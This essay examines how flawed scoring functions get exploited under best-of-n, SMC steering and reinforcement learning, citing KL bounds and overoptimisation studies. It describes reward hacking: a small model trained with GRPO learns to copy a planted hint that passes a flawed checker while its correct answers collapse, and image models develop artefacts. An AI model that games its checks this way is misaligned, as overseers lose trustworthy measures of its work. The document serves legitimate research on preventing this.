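Best-of-n limits how far a flawed score can change the outputs. If the base model produces outputs with a particular flaw with probability b, best-of-n returns one with probability at most n × b, because at least one of the n candidates must have the flaw. Best-of-16 can therefore raise the rate of a flaw from 0.1 per cent to at most 1.6 per cent, even if outputs with the flaw always score highest.

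The KL divergence has a similar limit, the upper bound that Beirami and colleagues proved. If no two outputs have the same score, the rank u of the chosen output has density n uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is

∫ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n, with u running from 0 to 1.

With 16 candidates, the limit is 1.84 nats.

Soft best-of-n also chooses from n independent candidates, so it can't raise the rate of a flaw more than n-fold either. SMC can, because it copies promising partial outputs and continues each copy differently, which multiplies the effect from one checkpoint to the next. In Singhal and colleagues' toxicity test, eight particles raised MDLM's toxicity rate from 0.3 to 64.7 per cent according to the steering classifier, while best-of-8 could have raised it to at most 2.4 per cent. The increase with SMC was roughly 200-fold, although such a low starting rate is hard to measure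 precisely.

In SMC, λ sets the limit. The tilted distribution multiplies an output's base probability by at most exp(λ × the range of the score). With scores between −2 and 2, that factor is 55 at λ = 1 and e⁴⁰ at λ = 10, which is too large to be a useful limit in practice. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty has the same limit if it reaches its target distribution exactly. Fine-tuning without the penalty has no such limit, because each update starts from the previously updated model, including any exploit that model has learned.

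### Two curves from 2022

Gao and colleagues measured this difference in 2022 on models from the GPT-3 series, using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning (RL). With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

R is the change from the base model's gold score. The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. The researchers chose the curve for best-of-n from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

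The formulas also show how far optimisation can go before it would erase the gain. For best-of-n, R peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For RL, R peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, where the divergence is 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods by KL divergence, a measure on which RL may look more forgiving, because the methods use it so differently. In best-of-n, it grows with the logarithm of n. If quality peaked at 100 candidates, it would take about five million candidates to lose the whole gain. In RL without a KL penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. According to the fitted curve, quality would return to its starting level after 2.7 times as many steps as it took to reach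 its peak.

RL also reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n did. Fine-tuning can therefore get more benefit from a flawed score if someone stops it in time. In their experiments, a KL penalty made training settle earlier, but models at the same distance from the base model had about the same gold score with or without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

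Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO and measured quality by GPT-4's judgements. The RL curve fitted those results too, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

### The same pattern in image models

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, fine-tuned an image model to raise its CLIP score and tracked its scores from two models of human preferences. After 200 steps, CLIP had risen by 3.4 per cent and the preference scores had barely changed. After 400 steps, CLIP was up by 7.3 per cent, but the preference scores had fallen by 2.8 and 4.4 per cent. Stopping at 200 steps would have kept nearly half the CLIP gain with almost no loss in the preference scores.

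The damage from fine-tuning can also be visible. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that Flow-GRPO eventually added grid-like patterns to images, which faded in and out as training continued. Ba and colleagues found that training is hard to correct once reward hacking becomes obvious, so their method removes the faulty score and returns to an earlier version of the model. With steering, the user can simply replace the score before generating the next image, because steering doesn't change the weights.

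Steering has caused less damage than fine-tuning in similar checks. When Ma and colleagues searched for images with a high CLIPScore, that score rose by 15 per cent and the aesthetic score fell by 2 per cent. Potaptchik and colleagues steered images with several models of human preferences and rated the results with the ones they had not used for steering. None of those ratings fell, and many improved. The base models and judges differ from those in the fine-tuning experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive.

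### How training can remove correct answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, built a task whose score had one known flaw. A small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace each of six digits with two others, using a table in the prompt. A program accepted the 12-digit answer if the last two digits were right. Each prompt also contained a hint with the wrong first ten digits and the right last two, so the model could get full reward by copying it. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO without a KL penalty.

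The share of accepted answers rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent, so nearly all answers were then accepted but wrong. All five runs changed in the same direction, and so did five more that started from a different mixture.

The program gave correct and copied answers the same reward, so the score didn't favour copying. Moya and colleagues attribute the shift toward copying to the way updates spread to similar answers. Copied answers were more common than correct ones at the start, so they had more influence on each update, and their influence grew with their share. Changes that make the model avoid rejected answers can also favour copying over solving the problem. Without a KL penalty, every mixture of accepted answers gets the full reward, so the objective doesn't penalise replacing correct answers with copied ones.

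Best-of-n would have behaved differently with the same scoring program, because it would choose at random among the accepted candidates. The ratio of wrong to correct answers among accepted ones would therefore stay at 39.1 to 30.5. If every prompt had these average shares, best-of-4 would match GRPO's acceptance rate, with 99.1 per cent of answers accepted, and would make correct answers more common, at 43.5 per cent. Best-of-n can't lower accuracy on any prompt here, because the program never rejects a correct answer. The tilted distribution also preserves the ratio, so fine-tuning with a KL penalty would too if it reached its target exactly.

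The experiment makes hacking unusually easy, because the researchers put the hint in every prompt and taught the model to copy. In a simpler simulation, the outcome depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. Accuracy rose throughout training when that share was 10 per cent, but fell from the beginning at 50 per cent.

Fine-tuning did much better once it had some reliable labels. Moya and colleagues checked a random quarter of the accepted answers, about 72 per run, and changed the updates to make wrong answers less likely, and accuracy reached 95.2 per cent. Best-of-n with the original program could not get much beyond 44 per cent, however many candidates it drew. To benefit from the labels, it would need a better score trained on them.

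### Scores that are too generous

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) examined which kinds of scoring error do the most harm in training. A 4-billion-parameter model explained why an access policy had allowed or blocked a request. Each policy covers 124,416 possible situations, so a program can compute exactly which facts determined a decision and how accurately an explanation cites them.

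One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant ones. Training on this verifier brought its score to 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Late in training, one explanation cited eight facts when only three mattered. Training on the exact score raised the true score to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

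The researchers also measured selection error, which is how often a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. For a given selection error, verifiers that overrated explanations on average did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. Overrating also did more damage in repeated experiments with other software and a second model, but how much more remained uncertain. In ten such runs with the flawed verifier described above, the final true score was 0.017 to 0.096 lower than with training on the exact score, compared with a gap of 0.218 in the original experiment.

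A verifier's scores can be too high or too low overall and still be safe to train on if they rank explanations correctly. One verifier used an out-of-date policy and gave scores that were far too low, but the true score still reached 0.875 and 0.840, about as high as with the exact verifier. Best-of-n also depends only on rankings, so it is useful to measure selection error on a few labelled examples before steering as well as before training, as long as the examples include some of the highest-scoring outputs.
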